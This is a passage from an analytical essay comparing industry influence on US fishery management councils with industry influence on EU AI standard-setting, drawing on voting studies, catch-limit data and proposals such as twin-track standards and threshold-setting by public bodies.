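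Taking part also takes time. Fishery councils met four times a year for up to a week, often far from large cities, and their decisions went through several advisory groups first. Almost 70 per cent of the members who answered the survey thought the public had enough opportunity to contribute, but only 22 per cent thought it took full advantage. Some members blamed apathy, but Eagle and colleagues put more weight on the cost and complexity of taking part, which are hard for unpaid people to manage. The same is probably true of AI standards, which take years to write. An engineer whose employer pays for the trips will probably still be there when the committee settles the wording, while a volunteer from a patients' group may have given up. In a committee that works by consensus, the others can easily drop an objection once the person who raised it stops coming.

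A member can also use up other people's time on purpose. Wei and colleagues give the example of a company that joins a standards committee and repeatedly stalls the conversation. Only one of the experts they interviewed suggested that this might be happening in AI.

A company with the only data has perhaps the strongest position. Suppose a committee has to set a maximum error rate for hiring software, and only the developers have run such software on a large scale. If they report that 5 per cent is the best anyone can do, the other members can't tell whether 2 per cent is possible. The developers can mislead the committee without lying, by choosing which test results to bring. Experts in the interviews complained that OpenAI had published less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies tended to share their most responsible uses of AI. Fishery councils are better off in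 this respect because government scientists assess the stocks, so members don't have to rely on the fishers' figures alone.

A vague rule leaves room for choice even when the data are good. A New England council member explained that when scientists recommend 782, they may mean that there is a 90 per cent chance that the right figure lies between 325 and 1,275. A council can pick a number near the top of that range and still claim to have followed the science. From 1985 to 1999 the Gulf council set its king mackerel quota at or below the middle of the scientists' range in only two years, and above the range in five.

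For AI, the equivalent would be a clause requiring companies to test for bias with "appropriate" methods. Everyone on the committee could support it, including consumer groups, who would be glad to see bias mentioned. The developer would then decide what was appropriate, and for most high-risk systems in the EU no outside body would check. The record of the vote would show only unanimous agreement.

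A former council member told Eagle and colleagues that most councils did not take roll-call votes, so the public could not find out later how each member had voted. Records of individual votes may therefore be missing, at least for the years up to 2003.

### Does this show that a rule changed?

The seat counts show that fishing interests had the opportunity to shape rules in their favor and, in many cases, a financial reason to do so, but they don't show that any rule changed. Holahan (2012), in *Investigating interest group representation on the Pacific Fisheries Management Council*, accepts that commercial fishing is over-represented but says it is unclear whether this leads to unsustainable policies.

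The figures that Eagle and colleagues collected for 2002 allow a rough comparison between the eight councils. In New England, the Mid-Atlantic, the South Atlantic and the Gulf, fishing representatives held 85 to 92 per cent of the appointed seats, and 37 to 44 per cent of the major stocks whose condition was known were overfished. In the North Pacific, they held 71 per cent of the appointed seats, and none of those stocks was overfished. These five councils seem to support the critics, but the other three show no clear pattern. Fishing interests held 75 per cent of the appointed seats on each of them, and the share of overfished stocks was zero in the Western Pacific, 20 per cent in the Pacific and 50 per cent in the Caribbean, where scientists could judge only two stocks. Eight councils that differ in so many ways can't settle the question.

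The North Pacific council also complicates the critics' case, since fishing representatives held five of its seven appointed seats. Eagle and colleagues offer several explanations for its apparent success. It set firm catch limits, rarely if ever exceeded the scientists' advice, and required independent observers on the larger boats. It also developed its practices while foreign fleets still dominated the waters off Alaska, when American fishers welcomed strict limits. Eagle and colleagues caution that nobody knew the condition of many North Pacific stocks, including some that supported the huge pollock fishery. Even so, the council seems to have managed its fish better than most other councils did.

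Okey (2003) and Eagle et al. (2003) also predate Congress's 2006 ban on setting catch limits above the level scientists recommend. The Gulf council could not now lawfully repeat its 1992 decision to exceed its scientists' recommendation.

The AI studies are further from showing that a rule changed. The number of experts who mentioned agenda-setting measures how widely they perceived it, and the interviewer had shown them the list of mechanisms. Most of them did not believe that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against drawing that conclusion. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Without more agreement on these goals, it is difficult to say which rules have moved away from the public interest.

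Birhane and colleagues' findings depended heavily on how they chose their articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of articles in the experts' collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters sample. For officials moving between government and industry, the figures were 24 and 5 per cent. The paper's list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes companies complaining about unfair rules, and governments repeating arguments that industry favours, which an official might do only because the arguments are right. But an ordinary seat on JTC 21 would probably not count as one of the mechanisms. The two closest entries are standard-setting by consortia that leave out other stakeholders and involvement in rule-making without a legal mandate. JTC 21 works at the Commission's request and includes trade unions, although Corporate Europe Observatory counts most of its members as working for companies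 or consultancies.

Birhane and colleagues say that their results do not show any effect on regulation, and offer them as a source of hypotheses. Yet they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a much stronger conclusion than 100 news articles can support.

### What the critics reply

Critics can reasonably answer that the proof is missing because companies and committees keep it private. Wei and colleagues chose interviews because most information about industry influence is not public. This is a good argument for opening up the records, but the secrecy itself is not evidence of capture, because a committee that did nothing wrong would look the same from outside.

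Another reply is that conflicts of interest do harm even if no rule changes. Eagle and colleagues argue that people easily persuade themselves that what is good for them is good for everyone, so an honest member can be biased without knowing it. They add that outsiders who expect a committee to ignore them stop taking part, which leaves insiders with less opposition. Okey similarly thinks unequal representation reinforces itself.

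Some council members said in the survey that rivals within the industry keep each other honest, because competitors are the quickest to embarrass a fisher who votes out of self-interest. Mueller and Yoo hope for something similar among AI companies. Eagle and colleagues reply that this ignores interests that have no seats, and conservation groups had almost none on the councils. The king mackerel quota supports their argument. Commercial and recreational fishers were competing for the same fish, and the council avoided a fight by giving more to both. Chipmakers, model developers and the firms that build on their models could likewise disagree about who should carry out a safety test and settle it by weakening the test.

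Okey has the most useful answer, an experiment in which Congress would fix by law how many seats each interest gets, with a larger share for the general public, and researchers would check whether fishery management improved. It would take years, because fish stocks recover slowly, and Congress would have to agree. A version for AI standards would be much easier to run. A standards body could have two groups draft the same clause, one with the usual members and one with fewer developers, and ask independent testers which text was stricter and which was easier to follow.

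## The case for keeping developers in the room but limiting what they decide

The people who know most about AI systems often gain from weak rules, so some reformers would split the work. Developers would explain how their systems behave and what a test would cost. People without a stake in the rules would make the choices that depend on public values, such as how much harm is acceptable and who should bear it.

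Fishery reformers had a similar idea. As the king mackerel case showed, a council that decides both how many fish to catch and who catches them can avoid a fight by raising the total. E Magazine's *Regional Councils* describes a bill by Representative Nick Rahall of West Virginia that would have separated the two decisions. A scientific committee would set the total for each species, and the council would only divide it up, with a wider range of people taking part than just commercial and recreational fishers. In 2006 Congress adopted a version of the first change by barring councils from setting totals above the scientists' recommendation.

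Lee Crockett, who directed a network of marine conservation groups, told the magazine that the councils' membership had made sense in 1976, when the aim was to replace foreign fleets with American ones. "Who is better placed to develop a fishery than fishermen?" he asked. But he doubted that fishermen should be solely responsible for managing the fishery afterwards. The job of standards committees has changed in much the same way. They spent decades making products work together, which manufacturers are good at, but the AI Act now relies on the committees to help protect fundamental rights.

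Congress could let scientists decide how many fish a stock can lose and still recover because that is largely a factual question. Research can't determine how many qualified people a hiring system may wrongly reject, so the AI reformers mostly want a public authority to set that limit, with scientists and companies advising it. Like the fishery reformers, they think people who profit from a looser limit shouldn't choose it.

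### The twin-track proposal

Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, who runs the firm Beyond Reach Consulting, propose sorting European standards into two tracks. The University of Birmingham describes the proposal in a press release about their report, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. On Track 1, the European standards bodies would keep writing standards that mainly help products work together or provide minimum protection for health and safety. A format for exchanging data between two AI systems would presumably go there.

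On Track 2, the European Commission would preside over a more open drafting process and issue the result as common specifications, which carry the same legal benefit as a harmonised standard. Track 2 would cover products that affect many kinds of people in many settings, especially if those people's interests conflict with the provider's or if protecting them is politically contested. Yeung thinks the standards for high-risk AI are a good example.

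Some standards would fit both tracks. Galvagna's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), written for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, describes a European standard on the colour contrast of lift buttons. Most of its drafters worked for Europe's five dominant lift manufacturers, and they chose a contrast that was too low for people with impaired sight. A lift standard seems to belong in Track 1, as a matter of minimum health and safety, but the conflict between passengers' and manufacturers' interests is a reason to put it in Track 2. Yeung and Shaw say the criteria still need to be worked out in detail.

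The Commission's refusal to cite the lift standard also suggests a milder remedy. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, told Galvagna about the case, and ANEC now wants to strengthen the present system instead of replacing it. CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* reports that ANEC is asking for clearer requests from the Commission and a permanent team inside it to assess finished standards. Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum would go further than Yeung and Shaw. The summary in EESC's *Expert hearing* records him telling the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, that the Commission should not outsource any standard that supports EU policy.

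Current law makes Track 2 difficult to use routinely. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission must first ask for a harmonised standard. It can write common specifications only if that request fails, for example because the standards bodies refuse, miss the deadline or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. It also can't do so if it has already cited a standard for the same requirement or expects to cite one soon. Recital 121 calls common specifications an "exceptional fall back solution". When JTC 21 was about to miss its August 2025 deadline, Yeung saw an opportunity for the Commission to step in, but the Commission waited for the committee.

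In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on standardisation that would keep common specifications as a fallback, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Yeung and Shaw would therefore have to persuade the European Parliament and the member states to change the proposal.

It is also unclear how the Commission would draft common specifications. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), objects that nobody knows who would take part or whether the process would be as open as the one it replaced, which is awkward for a proposal that promises more openness. Galvagna supports common specifications as one option and suggests consulting civil society and the wider public on them. But the specifications also need a vote by national representatives, who in similar procedures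 usually come from trade and economy ministries, and those ministries may well listen to industry too.

### An acceptable error rate

Members of JTC 21 seem to accept that some questions aren't theirs to answer. Galvagna interviewed seven people with experience of standards work in spring 2022, when the committee had just begun. One of them, Ansgar Koene of Ernst & Young, said that members "dance around" phrases in the Act such as "appropriate level of accuracy" because they feel they have no right to define social norms. David Filip of Huawei said a committee can work out how to reduce the number of workers killed by machinery, but not how much privacy workers should give up to avoid injury. They expected the committee to write procedures and documentation requirements and leave the thresholds to public authorities.

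This restraint doesn't help much if the authorities set no threshold, because the developer then has to choose one. The computer scientist James Davenport gave Galvagna the example of software that shortlists job applicants. If 80 men and 20 women apply and the program picks ten people, it could pick five women, to balance the list, or two, to match the applicants. Davenport said no UK or EU law specifies which is right, but the program has to do something.

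*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) examines the accuracy requirement using systems that detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. It identifies four choices: what to measure, how to weigh one measure against another, what data to test on, and what score is good enough. Even choosing what to measure involves a judgement about which errors matter. Because melanoma is very rare, a system that never reported it would almost always be right, so a sensible standard would also include the share of cancers found.

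Suppose a hospital tries two systems on 10,000 people, 9,000 with light skin and 1,000 with dark skin. To keep the sums simple, suppose 1 per cent of each group has melanoma.

| Cancers found | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned patients (90 cases) | 81 (90%) | 72 (80%) |
| Dark-skinned patients (10 cases) | 6 (60%) | 8 (80%) |
| Everyone (100 cases) | 87 (87%) | 80 (80%) |

System A passes and System B fails if the standard requires a system to find 85 per cent of all cancers, but the results reverse if it requires 75 per cent in each group. System A finds seven more cancers than System B, but it misses four in ten among dark-skinned patients. Engineers can fill in this table, but they can't work out which rule is better by taking more measurements. They could also make System A flag more moles on dark skin. If that found two more cancers and sent 100 more healthy people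 to a dermatologist, someone would have to decide whether finding each extra cancer justified 50 needless appointments.

Other questions about the same table have technical answers. A statistician can establish, without consulting the public, that ten cases are too few. Finding six out of ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent, while the same 60 per cent result from 300 cases would narrow the range to about 54 to 66 per cent. But the developer would have to find 290 more dark-skinned patients, and if it can persuade the committee that ten are enough, nobody will be sure that the gap exists. A committee can therefore decide a question of fairness while it appears to be discussing sample sizes.

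This is a serious problem for any scheme that sorts whole standards, or even clauses, into technical and political ones. A better division might be between preparing the options and choosing one. The committee would produce something like the table, with the cost of each rule and the uncertainty in each figure, and a public body would choose the rule. Critics of the developers would still need to check the options, since whoever prepares them can leave out an inconvenient one.

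Galvagna's proposed public benchmarking institute, which would decide how to measure risks to rights and what level of risk is acceptable, comes close to this. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that uniform thresholds can't work across uses as different as medicine and policing, so the institute would have to consider each use separately, which would be a lot of work.

Public authorities sometimes set numerical thresholds for possible discrimination. Under the "four-fifths rule" in the United States, if an employer selects 50 per cent of male applicants and less than 40 per cent of female applicants, the gap may indicate discrimination. Roberts and Ziosi's *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* cites an expert who said that deploying a standard based on this rule would be illegal in the UK. Such legal differences make it hard for an international committee to choose a threshold.

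### The Oxford proposal

Roberts and Ziosi, researchers at the University of Oxford, divide the work mainly by how fast the subject is changing. They interviewed 50 experts on AI standards about bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers understand bias fairly well in a program that sorts job applicants, but a language model produces text, changes often and is built into many other products, and experts don't yet agree on how to make one fair. ISO committees need agreement to pass anything, and they take 18 to 36 months to write a standard.

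Roberts and Ziosi therefore want standards bodies to concentrate on "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is already established, mostly through standards for management and process. Faster organisations would handle "leading-edge" issues, such as how to test a new kind of model. For example, a standard might require a company to test its model for harmful output, and MLCommons, an engineering consortium, might supply the test. MLCommons could then update the test without anyone reopening the standard.

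They rejected letting the newer organisations take over altogether, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did with network protocols. Internet companies needed common protocols for their products to work together, but AI standards mostly protect other people from harm, so companies have less reason to write good ones unless someone pushes them. This difference is also a good answer to Mueller and Yoo, who use the same history to support private standards.

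The test often determines how strict a rule is, and this counts against the Oxford proposal too. A standard that requires "testing for harmful output" means little until someone writes the test. If a consortium of developers writes it, developers decide more than they do now. Roberts and Ziosi say that the newer bodies work more closely with AI companies than the traditional standards bodies do, and interviewees told them that OpenAI and several other leading developers were largely absent from the traditional committees.

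The proposal would limit developers only if public bodies, such as AI safety institutes, wrote the tests that matter most. The institutes have the technical staff to do this, but their links with the ISO/IEC committee appeared weak, while MLCommons already had a formal liaison with it. The Commission's October 2026 proposal is closer to Oxford's approach than to Birmingham's. It would let other standards organisations contribute technical work on urgent or highly specialised subjects, so its effect will depend largely on which organisations the Commission chooses.

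### Helping civil society take part

A seat for civil society is of little use to a group that lacks the money or time to fill it. To become one of the four bodies that receive EU money for standards work, a group needs mandates from organisations in at least two thirds of EU countries, and none of the groups at Galvagna's workshop had them. Philippe Saint-Aubin, a trade union expert, estimated that each standard takes two to ten hours a month, and he and Filip thought an AI standard would take nearly five years. Some consumer groups had lost their good standing on national committees by missing meetings.

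Galvagna makes three proposals for getting more of these groups onto JTC 21:

- EU legislators would add new interests to the list of funded groups, such as privacy, education and fair elections. Under the present list, an environmental group has a guaranteed role in a standard for AI in schools, and a students' group does not.
- The Commission would widen its StandICT grants, which pay for individual experts' time and travel, to cover more kinds of fundamental rights expertise.
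- A central hub would follow the drafts, train newcomers and pass on the views of people who can spare only a few hours.

It is hard to tell how much difference this would make. Saint-Aubin's union federation commented on a 60-page standard and found its suggestions in a single footnote. ANEC worked on another standard for six years and changed one line. But Filip said that even industry experts are lucky to see one to three of their lines in a finished text. Outsiders may do better at the start of a project. In a group Koene chaired to write a standard on algorithmic bias, members without a computing background prompted it to add annexes on cultural differences and on the law in different countries.

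The standards bodies agree that they need more experts from unions and civil society, but put less weight on money as the obstacle. CEN and CENELEC (2025) name a lack of awareness and knowledge of the standards system as one of the biggest barriers. Saint-Aubin partly agrees, saying that unions would still be short of trained experts if they had more money. The AI Standards Hub, a British project that encourages participation in standards work, describes JTC 21 as the largest and most inclusive committee the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. But those experts don't all have the same time for the work. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted people paid by large technology firms to spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five.

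More participants can also slow a committee down. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that new members reopened nearly settled questions, often because earlier participants couldn't keep coming. Roberts and Ziosi recommend small grants that continue over time, which would help because the same person could stay until the end.

### Staff, speed and independence

The Commission may not have the people to run Track 2. Its observers on JTC 21 only comment on drafts, which is much less work than writing them, and Mueller and Yoo's point about salaries applies to Brussels as well as Washington. Yeung and Shaw can reply that the present system is slow too. The Commission says a European standard takes six years to develop on average, and it hopes to cut that to four. When the AI standards fell behind, CEN and CENELEC shortened their own procedure, and the law firm CMS reports critics'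 complaints that a smaller drafting group weakened consensus.

The Commission could save time by taking JTC 21's drafts and rewriting only the clauses that involve contested values. This would keep most of the engineers' work but could raise copyright problems. Kommerskollegium warns that common specifications based on ISO/IEC texts could lead to legal disputes if the Commission published them free of charge without paying for them.

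People without a stake are hard to find. When the Commission hired consultants to judge standards under other EU laws, it typically asked applicants for a master's degree or experience in the relevant industry. Galvagna found no similar request for knowledge of human rights law, and doubted that contractors should decide questions such as how much risk a biometric system may pose to asylum seekers. The Commission now uses its own staff for AI standards, which removes that problem. Academics are an alternative, but many of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about industry's influence on them too.

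Public salaries and long-term grants can make experts less dependent on industry for income, but they do less to reduce dependence on its data. An official who sets a threshold but cannot test the systems must still rely mostly on the developers' results.

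## Voting patterns and catch limits: does a stake change the result?

Taking decisions away from people with a stake helps only if the stake changes what they decide. Fishery councils are one of the few places where anyone has tested this. Some researchers have studied how members vote, and one has compared the catch limits councils set with those their scientists recommended. The results support critics of industry seats less than the number of those seats might suggest, though both methods would miss some kinds of capture.

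### Working out members' positions from their votes

The method for studying votes comes from research on legislatures and assumes that each member has a favourite policy, called an ideal point, somewhere on a line. On a fishery council, the line might run from very small catches to very large ones. A motion offers a choice between a new policy and the current one, and each member votes for whichever is closer to their ideal point. The halfway point between the two policies therefore separates supporters from opponents.

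Researchers can't observe an ideal point directly, but they can infer it from enough votes. Here is an invented council of six members from three states, voting on five motions.

| Member | State | Type of fishing | Motion 1 | Motion 2 | Motion 3 | Motion 4 | Motion 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Washington | Commercial | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Washington | Recreational | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
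| C | Oregon | Commercial | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | Oregon | Recreational | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| E | California | Commercial | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| F | California | Recreational | No | No | No | No | Yes |

A and B belong at one end of the line, and E and F at the other. C and D belong somewhere in the middle, but no exact order fits all their votes. C joined A and B on motion 2 while D didn't, and on motion 3 they swapped. Researchers deal with this by assuming that members only tend to vote for the closer policy. A common formula for the probability that a member votes yes is

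P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − m)))

Here x is the member's ideal point, m is the halfway point for the motion, and b measures how sharply the motion divides the council. If b is 2 and m is 0, a member at 1 votes yes 88 per cent of the time, a member at 0 votes yes half the time, and a member at −1 votes yes 12 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the values of x, m and b that make the recorded votes as likely as possible. For this council, it would place C and D at about the same point. Actual estimates need many more than five votes.

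Once the members have positions on the line, a researcher can look for what neighbours have in common. In the invented council, they come from the same state. Two members from the same state voted the same way in 13 out of 15 comparisons, while two members with the same type of fishing did so in only 14 out of 30. The commercial members, A, C and E, are spread from one end of the line to the other, rather than grouped together at some distance from the others as a bloc would be.

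Motion 5 doesn't help with any of this because everyone voted yes. The halfway point could lie anywhere beyond F, and the vote fits every arrangement of the members equally well.

### The Pacific council, 2006 to 2009

Holahan mapped the ideal points of the Pacific council's voting members from 2006 to 2009 and identified the coalitions they formed. The reasoning was that if commercial dominance leads to unsustainable policies, commercial members must vote as "a cohesive and distinct bloc". But where members came from explained their votes better than which interest group they represented.

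The timing matters because until 2010 the council could set a catch limit above its scientists' advice, so commercial fishers could have gained by voting together. Holahan's result therefore counts against the simplest account of capture, in which they form a bloc and outvote everyone else.

It is much weaker evidence against the other explanations, because Holahan's "must" is too strong. Members can loosen the rules for the whole industry without voting as a bloc. Suppose northern members want a larger catch off Washington and southern members want a larger catch off California. If each group votes only for its own increase, the record will show a geographic split, and perhaps neither motion will pass. If the groups agree beforehand to support each other, both motions will pass with nearly everyone in favour. The second outcome is worse for the fish, and the near-unanimous votes leave a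 researcher almost nothing to analyse. The Gulf council made roughly this kind of deal when it raised the king mackerel quota so that both commercial and recreational fishers could have more.

Industry influence may also work partly through geography. In 2010 Craig Thomas and two colleagues published an analysis of ten years of council votes. *Capture of the United States Regional Fishery Management Councils* (Dovell, 2018) reports their main finding as being that the state and federal officials on the councils tended to vote in line with the commercial and recreational interests of their states. If so, a state's official and its fishers would often vote together, and the votes would show a geographic pattern much like the one on the Pacific council. The two studies may well have observed the same behaviour, which Thomas and colleagues read as capture and Holahan read as evidence against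 it.

People from the same coast may also vote alike because they fish the same stocks and know the same harbours, and a state official may agree with local fishers because the fishers are right about local conditions. We can't tell from votes alone whether an official was persuaded or pressured. Dovell adds that officials don't hold a majority of the seats, so their votes may not decide what a council adopts, and that only four of the eight councils recorded individual votes that Thomas and colleagues could use.

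A more basic limit is that the formula above contains only the difference between x and m. If every member moved two units towards the industry's position, and the motions moved with them, every probability would stay the same and so would the map. Ideal points can therefore show how members differ from each other, but not how far the whole council is from the public interest, which must be known to establish capture.

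A researcher could partly get around this by including someone whose position is known on other grounds, such as the federal representative who opposed the Gulf council's king mackerel quota. If most council members were usually far from the federal representative's position, and always on the side of larger catches, that would be more worrying than any split among the fishers. The federal representative would still be an imperfect yardstick, since Thomas and colleagues found federal officials among those voting with local interests.

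### Unanimous votes and the Western Pacific council

Unanimous votes are a serious practical problem in testing whether a stake changes the result, because some councils produce a lot of them. On the Western Pacific council, which covers Hawaii and the US Pacific territories, votes by the appointed members "have traditionally been unanimous", according to Environment Hawaii's *NOAA Says Wespac Member Can't Vote On Fishing Rules for Expanded Monument*. In March 2016, for example, the council urged the fisheries service to speed up its rules on bigeye tuna quotas so that Hawaii's longline fleet could fish without interruption. Michael Goto, who by then owned part of the company that runs the Honolulu fish auction, voted for this with the rest of the council.

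Goto and everyone else may have thought it was good policy. But a researcher estimating ideal points would discard the vote, as they would motion 5 in the invented council, even though it is the sort of decision that worries critics. Anyone who applied Holahan's test to a council like this would find no commercial bloc or any other group.

This council usually votes unanimously, but not always. Samoa News' *Despite gov, Council again seeks to reduce size of LVPA* describes a vote at the council's 171st meeting to recommend shrinking an area of American Samoa's waters closed to large vessels, with a single member against. At the 194th meeting, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported, members split 9–2 over changes to fishing permits for a protected area. Votes like these help a little, since a 9–2 split places the two dissenters at one end of the line, but it doesn't show the order of the other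 nine.

The record also covers only the people who have a vote. In March 2026 the Western Pacific council voted to restore commercial fishing in several marine national monuments. *WESPAC Pursues Commercial Fishing in Papahānaumokuākea* (Lorenzo-Elarco and Lorenzo-Elarco, 2026), an opinion column against the decision, describes massive opposition and reports that so many people commented that a meeting due to end by five o'clock ran past eight. Even if most of the public would have voted the other way, the members' ideal points would look the same.

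Some important disagreements never come to a vote. A council that would reject a 20 per cent cut in the catch by eight votes to five may never vote on it, because the cut's supporters know they would lose and don't propose it. The members vote instead on smaller measures, on which they mostly agree, and the disagreement doesn't appear in the data. Members also settle things in committee. Environment Hawaii's *Wespac Advances Albatross Measure, Balks at Gear Change for False Killer Whales* describes a publicly announced online meeting of the Western Pacific council's executive and budget committee that the public could watch for 15 minutes, without sound. A member whom government lawyers have barred from voting can still join the discussion and tell colleagues how he would have voted.

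For these reasons, a finding that members with a stake vote as a bloc would be quite informative, but a finding that they don't should change a reader's view only slightly.

### Comparing catch limits with the scientists' advice

Dovell looked at what the council decided, instead of how members voted, in the same 2018 work. It is an undergraduate honours thesis in political science at Emory University, which normally gets less scrutiny than a journal article, and some of its conclusions go further than its data support. But Dovell assembled data that, to the author's knowledge, nobody had put together before, and reported enough detail for others to check the reasoning.

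Dovell searched council archives, meeting minutes, briefing books, federal regulations and fishery plans for the scientists' recommendations and the councils' limits, then calculated the percentage gap between them. If the scientists recommended 1,000 tonnes and the council chose 900, the gap is −10 per cent. The data contain 1,125 observations from 1998 to 2018, each for one species, one council and one year.

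Dovell then tested whether the gap changed with the share of seats held by commercial and recreational fishing interests. The shares, which range from 56 to 100 per cent, come from the government's annual reports to Congress on council membership. They presumably refer to appointed seats only, because officials always hold some of the other seats.

Comparing councils directly could mislead, because the North Pacific council, for example, might set cautious limits for reasons unrelated to its membership, such as the history of its fisheries. Dovell therefore used fixed effects, which remove any constant difference between councils, between species and between years. This roughly tests whether a council set higher limits than usual in years when fishing interests held more seats than usual. The full models also control for the number of natural disasters in the region and the party of the governors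 who nominate members.

The next table gives the main results. The third column shows how much higher the limit would be, relative to the scientists' figure, if the fishing share rose from the lowest value in the data to the highest. The last column gives the usual 95 per cent range, calculated from the standard errors in Dovell's thesis.

| Period and group | Observations | Predicted change in the gap | Rough 95% range |
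|---|---|---|---|
| All fishing interests, 1998–2018 | 1,125 | +19 points | +3 to +35 |
| All fishing interests, before 2010 | 607 | −6 points | −21 to +8 |
| All fishing interests, from 2010 | 518 | +20 points | +3 to +37 |
| Recreational interests only, from 2010 | 518 | +47 points | +4 to +89 |

Dovell had expected the opposite pattern. Before 2010 a council could ignore its scientists, so fishing members should have had the most room to loosen the limits then. From 2010 the scientists' figure was a legal maximum, so fishing members should have had little influence. Instead the fishing share made no significant difference before 2010 and a clear one from 2010 on. A difference of 20 points means that if a council with the lowest fishing share set its limit 30 per cent below the scientists' maximum, the model predicts that a council with the highest share would set it only about 10 per cent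 below.

The estimates for the two periods differ by about 26 points, and a rough calculation from the standard errors gives a range of 4 to 49 for the difference. So something probably changed around 2010, though the range is too wide to say how much. A significant result in one period and an insignificant one in the other wouldn't be enough to show a change, because the two estimates could still be close together.

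Recreational members account for the later result. When Dovell entered the two groups separately, a larger commercial share had no significant effect in either period, which does not support critics' focus on commercial fleets. Dovell suggests the groups differ because commercial fishers need fish to sell next year, while much of the money in recreational fishing comes from trips, equipment and licences. That is plausible, but the thesis does not test it. Angling businesses also have some reason to care about the stock, because they need customers who expect to catch something.

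### How often the councils exceeded the advice

Dovell reports that councils set catch limits above the scientists' recommendation in only 5 per cent of observations, and treats this as evidence in itself that industry had not captured the councils. The thesis gives this figure for the whole period from 1998 to 2018 in two places, but for the years before 2010 in two others.

Councils could not lawfully exceed the recommendation in the later years, so it matters whether the 5 per cent figure covers all 1,125 observations or only the earlier period. If it covers all of them, there were about 56 cases. If nearly all of those came before 2010, councils exceeded the advice about 9 per cent of the time when they were free to do so. If the figure covers only the earlier period, there were about 30 cases and the rate was 5 per cent. Either rate is low, and lower than someone who had read only about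 king mackerel would expect.

The rate may also be low because, in some cases where the scientists gave a range instead of a single number, Dovell used the highest figure in it. A council that always chose the top of the range would have a perfect record, so the measure misses some of the behaviour it is supposed to detect.

This may help to explain why *Answering Lord Perry's Question* (Eagle and Thompson 2003), which studied the Gulf council's king mackerel quotas, reached a different conclusion. It covered one stock on one council, mostly in years before Dovell's data begin. Both findings could be correct.

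Dovell also tested what made a council more likely to exceed the advice before 2010. Fishing interests as a whole had no significant effect, and a larger recreational share made it less likely. The strongest predictor was the governors' party. The model estimates an 83 per cent chance that a council would exceed the advice if all the region's governors were Republican, and a 1.5 per cent chance if all were Democratic.

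Those numbers are hard to take at face value, since it would be surprising if party mattered that much and councils exceeded the advice in fewer than one case in ten. The full version of this model used only 199 of the 607 observations. Models like this usually drop any species, council or year in which the outcome never varies, so the result probably rests on the few stocks where councils sometimes exceeded the advice.

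The direction of the result is more believable than its size. Because governors nominate members, state politics could influence a council without changing the number of seats labelled "commercial". Welch (2013), in *The Second Commons*, had already argued that reformers pay too much attention to who sits on the councils. On this view, the tragedy of the commons drives fishers to seek lenient rules wherever they can, including from elected politicians, so a council with fewer fishers would face the same pressure through other channels. Welch would rather change the incentives, for example by giving each fisher a tradable share of the catch.

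### Why this neither proves nor rules out capture

Dovell concludes that special interests did not capture the councils before 2010, and the evidence for that is decent but incomplete. The upper end of the range, +8 points, makes it unlikely that adding fishing members led to much looser limits on these councils in those years. It doesn't exclude a small effect, and a limit that is 5 per cent too high every year can damage a stock that is already low.

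The number of observations makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Dovell found records for six of the eight councils, and the North Pacific council supplied more than 400 of the 1,125 observations, while the Mid-Atlantic supplied about 70. A council has the same members for every species it manages in a given year. The later result, for 2010 to 2018, therefore depends on at most 54 different memberships, one for each council and year. Dovell adjusted the standard errors for this, but such adjustments work less well with few groups.

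The sample omits the Caribbean and Western Pacific councils because their archives were incomplete, and one of them is the council that usually votes unanimously. Dovell also focused on the species with the longest and most complete records. Councils that keep good records may be better run in other ways too, so the sample could well make the system look better than it is.

Council seats are not assigned at random, either. McGrew Rice, a charter captain from Hawaii, was not on the Hawaii governor's list of nominees in 2020. The governor of the Northern Mariana Islands nominated Rice instead, and the Secretary of Commerce approved another term, according to Civil Beat's *Proposed Updates To Federal Fishing Law Target Wespac* (2021). If people work this hard to keep a particular member, a council's membership partly reflects the policy that powerful people already want.

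In 2026 the Trump administration was working to open more of the Pacific to US commercial fleets. Civil Beat's *Wespac Stacks Seats With Fishing Industry Players As Marine Protections Erode* (2026) reported that some of the strongest allies of that effort would soon fill open seats on the Western Pacific council. If the council's catch limits then rise, a researcher will see more fishing members and higher limits. That correlation could be misleading, because the administration might have pushed the limits up whoever held the seats. Dovell's fixed effects for each year would remove a change that affected every council equally, but not one concentrated in a single region.

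The government sorts appointed members into commercial, recreational and "other", but some "other" members have ties to the fishing industry. In 2020 the "other" members of the Western Pacific council included its chair, Archie Soliai, who was the government relations manager for the StarKist tuna cannery in American Samoa. A year later they included Matt Ramsey, who ran the Hawaii programme of the environmental group Conservation International. The council had eight appointed members in 2020, six of them labelled as fishing interests. Counting Soliai as a seventh raises the fishing share from 75 to 88 per cent. Dovell's data don't cover the Western Pacific but use the same three labels, and errors of this kind usually make a real effect look smaller.

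The scientists' recommendation is also an unreliable benchmark. Dovell treats it as the public interest and counts limits above it as capture. But councils choose the members of their own scientific committees, so a council that wanted high limits could appoint scientists who tended to recommend them. The limit would then match the recommendation and still be too high. Dovell thinks this unlikely because members serve for very little pay, mainly for their professional reputation, and because most committees decide by consensus without publishing individual views, which makes it hard to put pressure on any one scientist. That privacy also makes it hard for outsiders to find out whether a scientist was pressured.

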